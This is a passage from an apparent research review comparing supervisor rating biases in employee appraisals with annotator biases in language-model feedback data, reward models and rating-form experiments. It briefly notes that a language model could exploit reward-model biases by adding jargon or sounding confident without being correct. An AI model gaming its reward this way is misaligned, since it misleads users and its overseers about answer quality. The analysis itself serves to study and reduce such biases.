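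Two supervisors could also disagree because they see different parts of an employee's work. *Uncertainty about Rater Variance and Small Dimension Effects Impact Reliability*, by Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues, gives the example of one supervisor who sees an employee with clients and another who sees the same employee managing logistics. If the employee is better at one than the other, the supervisors should disagree. In two samples of supervisor ratings, the paper attributes at least 27% of the variation to general effects, at least 49% to raters, and between 1% and 11% to dimensions. If half of the raters' 49% reflected real knowledge of the employee, the informative share of the variation would rise from about 27% to about 52%.

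Nobody knows whether half is the right figure. To get a plausible range, Jackson's team had to borrow from research on assessment centres, where trained assessors watch candidates do exercises. Hoffman's evidence is also weaker than it looks, because the correlations would be the same whether two bosses who share a view of a manager have both seen something real or both favour people who agree with them. The evidence also concerns only what raters in the same position share. For the larger share, which is individual to each rater, there is by definition no second rater to back up the first.

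Annotators who read the same two answers have equal opportunity to observe, so differences in what they could observe explain little of their disagreement. They may still disagree about what makes an answer good.

### Agreement between supervisors

The usual measure of agreement is the correlation between two supervisors' ratings of the same employees. Viswesvaran, Ones and Schmidt (1996), in *Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings*, combined earlier studies and found an average correlation of 0.52 for overall performance. This became the standard figure, although about three quarters of the people it was based on came from a single study by Rothstein. They also found that raters were always more consistent with themselves than with one another.

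*An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024) used 132 samples and a method that stops large studies from dominating the result. It found a higher average interrater reliability, 0.65 (0.57 for managerial jobs and 0.68 for others), and advised against quoting one figure for all jobs. Agreement also seems to be lower when employers use the ratings for decisions. Across 224 samples, it averaged 0.45 for these ratings and 0.61 for ratings that researchers collected for their own use.

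Developers who collect comparisons can convert these correlations into rates of agreement. If the ratings follow a normal curve, two supervisors whose ratings correlate at 0.52 will put a random pair of employees in the same order about 67% of the time. At a correlation of 0.65, they will do so about 73% of the time. Two people guessing at random would agree 50% of the time.

Averaging several raters gives steadier scores. If single ratings correlate at r, the averages of two separate groups of k raters should correlate at:

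k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Averages of four supervisors' ratings would correlate at 0.81 if r is 0.52, and at 0.88 if r is 0.65. As with annotators, though, averaging does not remove a bias that the raters share.

### Halo outside the laboratory

Thorndike gave halo its name in 1920, after looking at ratings from employers and the army. He wrote that raters were "unable to analyze out these different aspects of the person's nature and ...". *Procedures in employment psychology*, an early textbook, reports his results for one judge who rated 137 aviation cadets. The judge's scores for intelligence correlated at 0.58 with scores for leadership, 0.64 with character and 0.51 with physique.

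Intelligence and leadership may go together, so the correlation of 0.58 between their ratings is weak evidence of bias. The correlation between intelligence and physique is more suspicious, because it is hard to see why cleverer cadets should be so much fitter. Still, the ratings came from one judge, and Thorndike had no independent measure of either quality to compare them with.

Viswesvaran, Schmidt and Ones (2005), in *Is there a general factor in ratings of job performance?*, used 90 years of studies to estimate the size of halo. They compared correlations within one rater's scores with correlations between different raters' scores, much like Eckes and Jin's design, which gives each dimension to a different rater. After allowing for other kinds of measurement error, they found that halo inflated the correlations between dimensions by 33% for supervisors and 63% for peers. A true correlation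 of 0.60 between two dimensions would appear as about 0.80 in supervisors' scores and about 0.98 in peers' scores.

On this estimate, most of the correlation in supervisors' ratings was therefore real. After the team corrected for halo and other errors, a general factor still accounted for 60% of the variation, meaning that people who were good at one part of a job tended to be good at the rest.

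But the method counts anything that two raters share as real. If both supervisors have heard that an employee is a star, that reputation will link one supervisor's score for planning to the other's score for leadership, and the estimate of halo will be too low. In a related objection, Hoffman and colleagues argue that the 2005 analysis may have counted shared views as performance because it assumed, partly on the basis of Mount's study, that a rater's position has no effect. They estimated that general performance accounts for about 4% of the variation in raw ratings, compared with 27% in the 2005 analysis before its corrections. Because these estimates are so far apart, the 33% is better evidence that halo exists in workplaces than of its exact size.

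### Leniency on purpose

A supervisor who gives a mediocre employee a 5 may know that the work deserves a 3. If so, better anchors will not help. One way to find out is to collect the same kind of rating under two conditions, telling some raters that it will affect pay or promotion and others that it is only for research or for the employee's development.

Jawahar and Williams (1998), in *Where all the Children are Above Average*, combined 22 studies that varied the purpose like this, with a total sample of 57,775. Ratings for administrative purposes, such as pay, were higher by 0.32 standard deviations after correction for unreliability. The average hides large differences, though:

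| Comparison | Larger effect | Smaller effect |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Organisations, 0.41 | Laboratories, 0.09 |
| Raters | People in organisations, 0.50 | Students, 0.22 |
| Direction | Supervisors rating subordinates, 0.40 | Subordinates rating supervisors, 0.09 |
| What raters saw | Live behaviour, 0.41 | Videotape, −0.04 |

The effect was close to zero on videotape, which is how most experiments on formats and training present performance. Those experiments therefore tell us about raters who are trying to be accurate. (Only two of the 22 studies used videotape, so the figure itself is shaky.)

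Three studies supplied 92% of the people in the meta-analysis, so Jawahar and Williams gave every study equal weight. When they then removed the largest study, the average effect before correction fell only from 0.25 to 0.24. Variation between studies is a bigger problem. The estimated true effects ranged from −0.46 to 1.11, so an administrative purpose may make raters stricter in some settings.

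The effect of purpose was 0.34 with graphic scales, 0.18 with forced-choice scales and 0.03 with behaviourally anchored scales. Forced-choice scales make the rater choose between descriptions, so that it is hard to see which choice will raise the score. The differences between formats were not statistically significant, and the figure for anchored scales comes from only two studies, so it is weak evidence that anchors reduce the effect.

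Murphy and Cleveland listed four kinds of goal that raters may pursue: motivating the employee, keeping a relationship pleasant, making their own team look good, and living up to an idea of themselves, such as the boss with high standards. In 2004 Murphy and colleagues reported that such goals have a substantial influence on ratings. Most of these goals lead supervisors to inflate scores, and employers rarely reward them for accuracy or punish them for generosity.

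These motives make managers more generous to some people than to others. Jawahar and Williams cite interviews in which managers described raising the ratings of people they liked and lowering those of people they saw as rebellious. Such errors change how employees rank against each other. In reward data, the nearest parallel is an annotator with something to gain from a particular score.

It has proved harder to predict which raters will be generous. McNeal (2019), in *The Effects of Rater Performance and Perspective on Rating Leniency*, expected high performers to be harsher judges, since they might measure others against themselves. Records from a multinational healthcare organisation did not support this. The only link was that raters who scored their own performance higher were slightly more lenient, perhaps because they rate everyone generously, including themselves.

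### Should employers stop using ratings?

Gorman and colleagues joined a debate on abolishing ratings that had begun at a 2015 conference of industrial psychologists in Philadelphia. Speakers for abolition called performance rating a failed experiment. They argued that raters disagree, that researchers have no good way to tell whether a rating in an organisation is right, and that decades of work on formats and training have not made workplace ratings much better. They thought this work had misdiagnosed the problem, because supervisors can rate accurately but have little reason to.

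The speakers who argued for keeping ratings accepted that employers often handle them badly, but said that someone still has to decide who gets a raise. Many companies that claim to have dropped ratings ask managers to recommend a bonus percentage, which is still a rating. Written comments alone would be less reliable than ratings. Ratings from several people in similar positions can be quite reliable when combined, and researchers have used ratings successfully in thousands of studies of hiring tests.

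Both sides can be right, because they are partly talking about different ratings. The defenders' thousands of studies support ratings collected for research, while the argument about motives concerns ratings that decide someone's pay. If motive is the main problem, the poor record of better forms in workplaces doesn't show whether they would work with raters who have no stake in the result. The speakers for abolition also pointed to the arbitrary standards researchers had used to judge ratings, a problem that would remain even if every rater were honest.

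### The missing true scores

Suppose one supervisor gives her team 4s and 5s and another gives his team 2s and 3s. She may be lenient, he may be severe, or she may have the better team. The scores fit all three explanations equally well unless somebody else rates both teams. A second rater helps to separate the explanations but cannot establish what ratings the employees deserved, because two supervisors can make the same mistake. Even Jawahar and Williams's result, the clearest evidence of motive here, shows only that the purpose of an appraisal affects the ratings, not that the lower ratings were the accurate ones.

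Ratings can be checked against an outside standard, but this is expensive. In the 1980s the American armed forces began to develop hands-on tests, in which soldiers carry out the tasks of their job, to compare with ratings from supervisors, peers and the soldiers themselves. The National Research Council expected the project to cost more than $30 million by 1992, for some 9,000 troops in 27 occupations. The tests measure what a soldier can do on the day of the test, while a supervisor's rating also reflects what the soldier does when not being tested, so a difference between the two would not prove the supervisor wrong.

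## Audits of human feedback data for language models

Like performance appraisals, feedback datasets for language models rarely come with true scores. But they include the rated text, so a researcher can compare its features with the scores, whereas nobody can rewatch an employee's year. Such an audit can show that scores rise with something irrelevant, such as the number of emojis in an answer, but it is much harder to show from released ratings alone that the raters were wrong.

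### Helpfulness and correctness in HelpSteer2

Wang and colleagues report how strongly each HelpSteer2 dimension correlates with helpfulness, and give the same figures for the earlier HelpSteer dataset. They also report agreement between annotators, using a kappa statistic that penalises large disagreements most. A kappa of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Dimension | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 | Agreement, HelpSteer2 |
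|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.55 |

Helpfulness and correctness correlate at 0.94, so they are almost the same score. Given how widely each one varies, the difference between them has a standard deviation of only about 0.4 points on a five-point scale. Their weights of 0.65 and 0.8 in the HelpSteer2 reward formula therefore work much like one weight of 1.45 on a single quality.

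This could be a halo effect, but accurate annotators would also produce a high correlation, because a wrong answer is seldom helpful. Wang and colleagues suggest that correctness matters more in the newer data because nearly all the answers are coherent (the average is 3.64 out of 4), so accuracy separates good answers from bad ones. The correlation may also have risen because the scores contain less random error, which would raise it even if annotators judged exactly as before. HelpSteer had one annotator per answer, while HelpSteer2 had at least three and discarded many of their scores.

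The agreement figures give a further clue. If annotators' errors on helpfulness have nothing to do with their errors on correctness, disagreement limits how high the correlation can go:

highest possible correlation = √(reliability of helpfulness × reliability of correctness)

If the kappas are treated as rough reliabilities, the correlation between scores for the two qualities should be at most 0.79 for single annotators and 0.92 for averages of three, even if the qualities are identical. The actual correlation is above both limits, but if it was calculated from averages, it is too close to 0.92 to prove much.

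In the last round of cleaning, the team removed the samples in which annotators were more than two points apart on helpfulness, about 10% of the total. Agreement on helpfulness necessarily rose, by 0.085. Agreement on correctness rose by 0.078, although the filter did not use correctness ratings, while agreement on complexity and verbosity rose by only about 0.01. Annotators who disagreed about helpfulness evidently tended to disagree about correctness too.

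Halo could produce this pattern, but so could differences in whether annotators check facts. An annotator who looks up a date and finds it wrong should lower both scores, while a colleague who doesn't look it up will lower neither. A developer who keeps the individual scores could also correlate one annotator's helpfulness score with another's correctness score, as Viswesvaran and colleagues did with supervisors. To tell the two explanations apart, however, the developer would need answers with known errors, some written well and some badly.

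The size of a correlation also depends on what the researcher averages. In *Putting HUMANS first* (2026), people rated 776 conversations with seven models. Their scores for how well the model understood them correlated with overall satisfaction at 0.67 across conversations and at 0.95 across the seven models' averages, where it was the lowest correlation of the four dimensions. Averaging about 110 conversations per model removes most of the scatter, so correlations between model averages are very weak evidence of how well a rater distinguishes one quality of an answer from another.

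### Top marks in SummEval

SummEval contains summaries of 100 news articles by 16 summarisation systems. Three experts rated the summaries from 1 to 5. In these ratings, consistency means that a summary's claims match the article. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) reports how often people gave each score.

| Score | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
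|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2% | 0% | 2% |
| 2 | 14% | 7% | 2% | 5% |
| 3 | 36% | 2% | 8% | 27% |
| 4 | 20% | 0% | 2% | 44% |
| 5 | 25% | 89% | 88% | 22% |
| Average | 3.5 | 4.7 | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The experts' average scores for consistency and fluency were far above the midpoint, which the traditional test treats as a sign that raters are very lenient. But the scores are accurate if the systems wrote fluently and seldom invented facts. The same experts gave a 5 for coherence only a quarter of the time, so they weren't lenient about everything.

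The raters could still have been lenient about consistency alone. Checking it means comparing the summary with the article line by line, and a rater who skims may give a 5 whenever nothing looks wrong. They gave almost no 4s, which suggests that they treated the scale more or less as a yes-or-no question. In one place, though, the paper describes the consistency figures as majority votes, which could hide some disagreement. Language models can't supply the missing standard here either. Without scored examples in the prompt, the share of 5s for consistency ranged from 18% to 97% across the six models that Calderon and colleagues tested.

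Even if the consistency scores are fair, they would make poor reward data. Two summaries drawn at random would have the same consistency score about 80% of the time, compared with about 25% for coherence, and tied pairs contain no preference to learn from. A rater who gave every summary a 5 for consistency would also match the experts on 89% of them, so a simple accuracy check would miss someone who wasn't reading.

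### Differences between annotators

Estimates of severity depend on overlap between annotators, but Wang and colleagues note that any given pair of HelpSteer2 annotators rarely rated the same set. A many-facet Rasch model might still connect most annotators through chains of shared answers, but each link would depend on only a few scores. Cong and colleagues estimated the severity of human raters of summaries, but they fitted separate models to people and to language models, so the two sets of severities don't share a zero point unless something else links them.

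Agreement figures are easier to find. Calderon and colleagues report that the SummEval experts' scores differed by 0.51 points on average and correlated at 0.74. In 10k Prompts, where community volunteers rated the quality of prompts from 1 to 5, the average difference was 0.84 points and the correlation was 0.41, lower than the correlations usually found between two supervisors' ratings. A correlation is not affected when one rater is consistently stricter than another, so the volunteers disagreed about more than how strict to be. The experts' 0.74 may overstate their agreement, because it appears to pool four qualities with very different averages.

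Differences between annotators can decide which model wins an evaluation. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), three annotators rated emotional writing by eight systems. Dropping one annotator changed the winner in two of three cases, and Claude 3 Haiku came first with one panel and last with another. The Kendall correlations between pairs of annotators' rankings were −0.36, 0.07 and 0.00. If there were no ties, −0.36 means that two annotators disagreed on the order of 19 of the 28 pairs of systems.

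The eight systems' average ratings were only 0.34 points apart, so some changes in their ranking are to be expected. Even so, each extra emoji was associated with a rating about 0.16 points higher, so a difference of two emojis corresponded to nearly the whole gap between the best and worst systems. Smaller models had seemed to outperform larger ones, but the advantage disappeared when the researchers compared only outputs with the same number of emojis.

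Disagreement among annotators also matters when researchers evaluate a reward model. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared the scores of language models, reward models and LLM judges with average human ratings of answers to open-ended questions. The scores matched the ratings less closely when answers were similar in quality or when people disagreed about them. Part of this is a statistical effect, because when people rate a group of answers about equally, the ratings vary little and any rater's correlation with them will fall.

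### Quality checks and pay

HelpSteer2 gives the fullest published account here of how checks affect scores. Agreement on helpfulness was 0.47 in the initial collection, 0.71 after a series of improvements, and 0.79 after the final filter. Agreement on coherence rose from 0.17 to 0.39 and then 0.43 at the same stages. For the improvements, Wang and colleagues and their contractor clarified how the guidelines apply to awkward cases, such as whether coherence covers earlier turns of a conversation. The contractor also removed the work of people who consistently disagreed with others.

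Clearer guidelines may well have improved the annotators' judgement, but some of the other steps would raise agreement even if they hadn't. When the first three annotators were far apart on helpfulness, the contractor added two more, and the team kept only the three scores that agreed best. Suppose the five scores, from 0 to 4, are 1, 1, 3, 4 and 4. Keeping the closest three (3, 4 and 4) raises the average from 2.6 to 3.7. If the two people who gave a 1 had spotted a false claim that the others missed, the team would have discarded the only correct scores. Wang and colleagues accept that some disagreement reflects real differences in preference, and set the final filter at two points as a compromise.

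Checks like these also give annotators a motive to guess what others will say, because they can lose work for disagreeing. The safest guess is usually a score near the middle or the score most answers get. This motive is milder than a supervisor's, but an annotator who guesses this way will look reliable.

Pay per item could create a different motive, to work fast. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tried to counter it in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, a study of biases in reward models. For most of their comparisons, they paid $1 for a task of three to four minutes, or about $15 an hour, and let each person do at most three tasks per study. They also required a written explanation for each choice and warned that they would not accept careless work. These precautions seem sensible, but neither this project nor HelpSteer2 varied the pay or the time allowed, so neither can show how much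 pay or time changes the scores.

### What PRISM participants rewarded

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, reanalysed PRISM, a dataset of slider ratings that Kirk and colleagues collected in late 2023. They used 29,347 ratings by 1,396 participants, who each gave an opening prompt to up to four of 21 models at a time. Before the conversations, participants said how important seven qualities were to them, including factuality, safety and creativity. After each conversation, they rated the answer they had liked best on the same seven qualities and explained why they chose it.

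From the text of each answer, Chen and colleagues calculated 12 features. Seven were meant to match the qualities in the survey. For safety, for example, they counted phrases of caution. The other five were things the survey never mentioned, including length, lists and headings, and phrases of refusal such as "as an AI". Their main model was:

rating = level for this conversation + weighted sum of the 12 features + effect of the model + effect of screen position + error

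The first term absorbs everything the answers in a conversation have in common, including the participant's severity. The weights therefore describe how one person rated competing answers to one prompt. For an increase of one standard deviation in a feature, the rating changed by:

| Feature | Change on the 1–100 scale |
|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 |
| Relevance to the prompt | +3.69 |
| Lists and headings | +1.93 |
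| Coherence | +1.58 |
| Phrases of caution | +0.05 |
| Refusals and AI disclaimers | −2.14 |

Length had the largest weight. It mattered more for long prompts and in conversations about controversial topics, where participants also penalised refusals less. Later in each conversation, participants compared two answers from the same model, so a preference for longer answers could not be explained by one model being better. Length had a smaller weight in these comparisons, but it was still positive, at 1.84 points.

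Participants were judging more than length. The scores within a typical conversation were 52 points apart. The model and the screen position explained 19.5% of the variation within conversations, and adding all 12 features raised this to 25.6%. The list therefore leaves out most of what made people prefer one answer to another.

The features were also somewhat related to the seven ratings of the favourite answer. Participants rated a favourite as more factual and informative if it was longer than its competitors, and as more helpful if it had more lists and headings. These links were weak, at less than a tenth of a standard deviation. But for five of the seven qualities, the survey never mentioned the feature with the strongest link.

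Participants who said they cared more about a quality did not reliably give more weight to the text feature designed to match it. The features may have measured the qualities poorly, because the same participants did prefer models that other people had rated highly on that quality. Concrete requests were more informative than these stated preferences. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave less weight to length.

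Most participants rewarded length, but to different degrees. The average weight on length was 0.23 standard deviations of a person's own ratings, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If the weights are normally distributed, only about 9% of participants preferred shorter answers, other things being equal. Adding annotators from this pool would therefore not cancel the preference. Correcting each annotator separately would be difficult because the median participant had six conversations, and the weights estimated from one half of a person's conversations had a correlation of only 0.02 with those from the other half.

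### Whether longer answers were better

A preference for longer answers is an error only if they are no better, and in PRISM they may well have been better. The median answer had 57 words, and about 13% of answers stopped mid-sentence because of a length limit, though the coherence feature should account for part of the effect of these cut-offs. In written comments, 24% of participants asked for longer answers and 7% for shorter ones, according to the researchers' coding rules.

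In HelpSteer2, the length of an answer correlates with helpfulness at only 0.08. Its answers were longer, at about 1,500 characters on average, so extra length may have added less. The correlation also mixes answers to different prompts, which can hide a preference for longer answers to the same prompt. For example, a long answer to a hard question may be worse than a short answer to an easy one. Developers who train on comparisons need the correlation among answers to the same prompt.

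PRISM can't be used to test properly for halo, because participants rated the separate qualities only for their favourite answer. Looking only at winners also distorts the correlations. A clumsily written answer can win only if it is better in some other way, so among winners good writing may go with weaker content even if the two are unrelated in general. This selection lowers the correlations while halo raises them, and the two effects can't be separated with these data. The high average ratings, such as 85 out of 100 for safety and 84 for fluency, are also no evidence of leniency, because they cover only answers that participants had already preferred to the alternatives.

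The link between length and perceived factuality is also hard to interpret because the survey item combined two qualities, "factual and informative". A longer answer usually contains more information, so participants could have judged informativeness correctly without having any opinion about factuality. Chen and colleagues had no independent check on whether any answer was true, and they describe their results as associations from one dataset of older models. They planned only some of the analyses in advance and added the one linking features to perceived qualities later.

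### Style mistaken for accuracy

Chen and colleagues cite *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), in which Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo compared perceived factuality with actual factuality and found that people judged assertive answers to be more factual than they were. This kind of halo should worry developers most, because a language model can learn to sound sure without learning to be right. The comparison is also better evidence than a correlation between two scores, because it includes the facts that the scores are supposed to track.

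Later studies have linked more features to high ratings, but those described here did not test assertiveness again. Chen and colleagues' 12 features do not include it, and Bharadwaj and colleagues studied length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature while keeping the rest as similar as possible, then showed people both versions. On average, people slightly disliked the exaggerated version (the correlation between the features and their choices was −0.12).

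So style doesn't always mislead readers. But the rewrites were heavy-handed. In one, exercise "promotes adipocyte lipolysis for BMI normalization", which most readers would find irritating next to a plain statement about body weight. The participants also had to justify their choices, so they may have read more carefully than a hurried annotator would. An answer in ordinary, confident prose, with facts that are tedious to check, is more likely to mislead than these rewrites were.

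### From annotators' choices to a reward model

Bharadwaj and colleagues also examined where reward models get their biases. They took four open reward models that had all learned from the same collection of preference data, Skywork, which includes HelpSteer2. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, they looked at those where only one answer had a given feature. The answer with a list was the preferred one 65.5% of the time, and the answer with jargon 54.4%. (They describe these as human choices, but Skywork combines several datasets, and some of the labels may have come from elsewhere.)

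They then gave the reward models the rewritten pairs. Across the five features, the reward models' choices had a correlation of 0.36 with the exaggerated feature, while people's choices had a correlation of −0.12. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models chose differently from the majority of people on more than half of the pairs. Lists were an exception, because people chose them about as often as the reward models did. Whether favoring lists counts as a bias depends on whether the developer thinks readers are right to like them.

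At first sight, a 54% lean towards jargon looks too small to explain so much disagreement. But the Bradley–Terry formula shows how it could. If jargon were the only difference between two answers, the best-fitting gap in rewards would be:

log(0.544 / 0.456) ≈ 0.18

This gap of 0.18 is tiny, but it decides the result whenever two answers are otherwise equal. A reward model that had learned the lean exactly would therefore choose the jargon in every perfectly matched pair. The researchers counted which answer scored higher but ignored the size of the difference, so their figures can make a slight preference look strong. Even a slight preference would be a problem in training, because a language model could gain the extra 0.18 on every answer by adding jargon.

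The evidence suggests but doesn't prove that these biases came from the training data. The features were more common in preferred answers, and the reward models favoured them, but nobody retrained the same models on data without the imbalance. In real pairs, the answer with jargon may also have shown more expertise, so part of the 54% may reflect quality. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) found a similar pattern in another preference dataset, Anthropic's HH-RLHF. Their models predicted the preferred answer better when also given its length, signs of refusal, a toxicity score and its similarity to the prompt. But toxicity and similarity to the prompt are reasonable grounds for a preference, so the improvement doesn't measure bias.

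Bharadwaj and colleagues showed that new data can reduce the biases. They took pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, rewrote the worse answer to add it, and trained the reward models to score the original better answer above the rewritten one. Disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5% on average, with the largest improvements for vagueness and jargon, and scores on a general benchmark hardly changed. Disagreement rose for lists, from 12.6% to 17.3%, and for flattery, from 40.6% to 44.4%. Before this training, the reward models had favored lists as much as people did, and flattery somewhat less, so training against these features moved them further from people's preferences.

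## Experiments that change what human annotators are asked

Researchers can test how a rating form affects judgements by giving people identical texts under different scales or instructions. An audit of a finished dataset can't show how the same annotators would have judged the same answers on a different form. Some researchers have also trained a model on each set of judgements to see whether the change in the form affected the model too.

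### Ratings against comparisons

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) took 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca-7B, a small early chat model. Thirteen crowd workers scored the answers one at a time from 1 to 7. Another 13 saw the pairs side by side and picked the better answer or called a tie. Both groups had the same guidelines on accuracy, coherence and harmlessness. Four people judged each item, and the researchers combined three of those judgements. They then checked whether the higher-scoring answer also won the comparison.

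| | Comparison: tie | Comparison: answer 1 wins | Comparison: answer 2 wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal scores | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| Answer 1 scored higher | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Answer 2 scored higher | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

The two formats agreed on only 40.6% of the pairs. In most of the disagreements, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. The formats produced opposite winners in 14.2% of all pairs, or about a third of the pairs where both produced a winner.

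Much of this may have little to do with format. Bansal and colleagues also measured how well a fourth person's comparison matched the verdict of the other three, with half credit when only one side called a tie. Agreement was 62.7%, and the table gives 63.1% between formats by the same measure, so changing the format seems to have mattered about as much as changing the person. Guessing with the same proportions of ties would give about 56%, so these answers were evidently hard to tell apart. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because two panels of three should agree more often than one person and a panel. Format may therefore have some effect that this comparison doesn't show. People are also inconsistent when the format stays the same, as the repeated comparisons in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* showed.

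Bansal and colleagues think people attend to different qualities when they score answers than when they compare them, but their evidence for this is weak. According to their abstract, people who score answers favour dense ones, while people who compare answers favour accurate ones. In the example they describe, however, the people comparing preferred the denser answer, and the people scoring marked it down.

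The researchers had too few human judgements to train a model, so they used judgements by GPT-3.5, training one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons. Each reward model then picked the best of 64 Alpaca answers, and people compared its choice with an answer from an older OpenAI model. Random Alpaca answers won 33.9% of these contests, compared with 39.2% for answers picked by the model trained on ratings and 45.1% for those picked by the model trained on comparisons. When people scored the answers instead, the gains over random choice were 5 points for the model trained on ratings and 4.3 for the one trained on comparisons. The researchers conclude that each kind of evaluation favours the model trained in its own format. But each win rate comes from 553 prompts and has a margin of error of about 4 points, so there is no good evidence that the model trained on ratings was better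 under either evaluation.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) collected both ratings and preferences from the same people. Annotators scored two answers on the five HelpSteer2 dimensions, then chose one of six verdicts, ranging from the first answer being much better to the second being much better. The verdicts correlated at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness scores. This agreement is much closer than Bansal and colleagues found, but the annotators had just given the scores and may have chosen verdicts to match. The team had also dropped outlying judgements.

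When two answers had the same helpfulness score, the annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that comparisons pick up finer differences than a five-point scale. Their method of combining verdicts could produce much of it by chance, though. Between three and five people judged each pair, the team kept the three most similar verdicts, and the form had no option for a tie. Suppose everyone sees no difference and picks "slightly better" for one side at random:

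- With three annotators, all three agree 25% of the time, which counts as a preference.
- With four, at least three agree 62.5% of the time.
- With five, at least three always agree, so every pair appears to have a winner.

The reward models are better evidence. Wang and colleagues trained them from the same 70-billion-parameter language model and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which the model has to score the better of two answers higher. To use the strength of a preference, they tried two changes to the usual loss. One requires the preferred answer to lead by a margin m, which is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better":

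loss = −log sigmoid(r_A − r_B − m)

The other multiplies the loss by m, so that a "much better" pair counts three times as much as a "slightly better" one:

loss = −m × log sigmoid(r_A − r_B)

| Data | Training | RewardBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | All five dimensions | 92.4 |
| Ratings | Helpfulness only | 93.0 |
| Comparisons | Direction only | 91.5 |
| Comparisons | Strength as a margin | 91.5 |
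| Comparisons | Strength as a weight | 92.7 |
| Both | Helpfulness ratings, then weighted comparisons | 93.7 |

The best model trained on ratings and the best trained on comparisons scored 0.3 points apart, which is less than the sampling error of about half a point on a test of this size. Ignoring the strength of preferences made a larger difference, lowering the score by 1.2 points. Combining the formats gave the best result, although a developer would have to pay to collect both. The datasets also don't match exactly, because the team dropped about a third of the pairs before training on comparisons, either because annotators disagreed widely or because their average verdict was near zero.

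Wang and colleagues then used the combined reward model, after a further adjustment that raised its score to 94.1, to train language models. One training method lifted a model's score on the Arena Hard benchmark from 55.7 to 85.0. Their main results don't show whether the choice of format affects the finished model, because they include no language model trained from ratings alone to compare with one trained from comparisons alone. They do include three language models trained directly on the comparisons, one for each way of treating preference strength. These scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9 on the same benchmark, with a margin of error of about 2.7, so preference strength made no visible difference here, although it had helped the reward model.

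*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) later tested the two formats with LLM judges instead of people. It found that irrelevant features flipped about 35% of the judges' preferences but only 9% of their absolute scores.

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, give a mathematical reason for collecting some absolute judgements as well as comparisons. (The "anchors" in their title are thresholds, not words on a scale.) They treat people's opinions of an answer as a normal distribution with mean r and standard deviation s, where a larger s means more disagreement. With Φ as the cumulative normal probability:

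P(A preferred to B) = Φ((r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

Doubling every r and every s leaves this probability unchanged, so comparisons alone can't fix how much people disagree about an answer. Judgements about whether the answer passes a low threshold τ₁ and a high threshold τ₂ can. If z₁ and z₂ are the normal scores for the shares of people who say it passes each one, then:

s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s × z₁

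Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1. If 84% of people place an answer above the low threshold and 50% above the high one, z₁ is 1 and z₂ is 0, so the average quality r and the spread of opinion s are both 1. If the shares are 69% and 50%, r is still 1 but s is 2. Fang and colleagues trained reward models and language models this way and report better results than with other methods. But they made the threshold labels by applying thresholds to existing scores, mainly from reward models and LLM judges, and did not ask people a new question.

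### The range of the numbers

In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) changed only the range of a numeric scale. Twelve graduate students scored 150 items from 0 to 5, from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100, in sessions about a week or more apart. The items came equally from six benchmarks and included summaries, chatbot answers and pairs of sentences to judge for similarity. They report reliability as an intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters give identical scores and falls when they differ, even if one is only stricter than another.

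| | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 raters | 0.957 | 0.941 | 0.953 |
| Six women | 0.933 | 0.932 | 0.920 |
| Six men | 0.904 | 0.836 | 0.898 |
| All 12, chatbot answers only | 0.899 | 0.895 | 0.862 |
| All 12, summaries only | 0.930 | 0.943 | 0.963 |

These figures are for the average of a whole panel. A reward dataset has far fewer raters per answer, and a single student's ratings would have a reliability of about 0.65, 0.57 and 0.63 on the three ranges.

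Reliability shows no clear trend from coarse to fine scales. The dip at 0–10 comes almost entirely from the men, and there were only six of them, so one or two who used that scale oddly could have caused it. The chatbot answers had the lowest reliability on the 0–100 scale, while the summaries had the highest, but each of those rows is based on only 25 items.

The students could use fractions on every scale, so someone who wanted to give 74 out of 100 could give 3.7 out of 5. The experiment therefore tests how people respond to a range of numbers, and provides little evidence about how many separate points a scale should have. Li and colleagues used the scores to evaluate LLM judges that had scored the same items, and did not train a model on them.

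### Five layouts for one labelling task

The most complete experiment on form design concerns tweets. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, had 917 people in the United States label 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. Each person labelled up to 50 tweets. They all read the same definitions and scored examples, but the researchers randomly assigned them to one of five layouts:

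- **A:** one screen per tweet, with buttons for hate speech, offensive language and neither. People could choose both labels.
- **B:** two screens per tweet, the first about hate speech and the second about offensive language.
- **C:** the same as B, in the opposite order.
- **D:** all the tweets for hate speech, then all of them again for offensive language.
- **E:** the same as D, in the opposite order.

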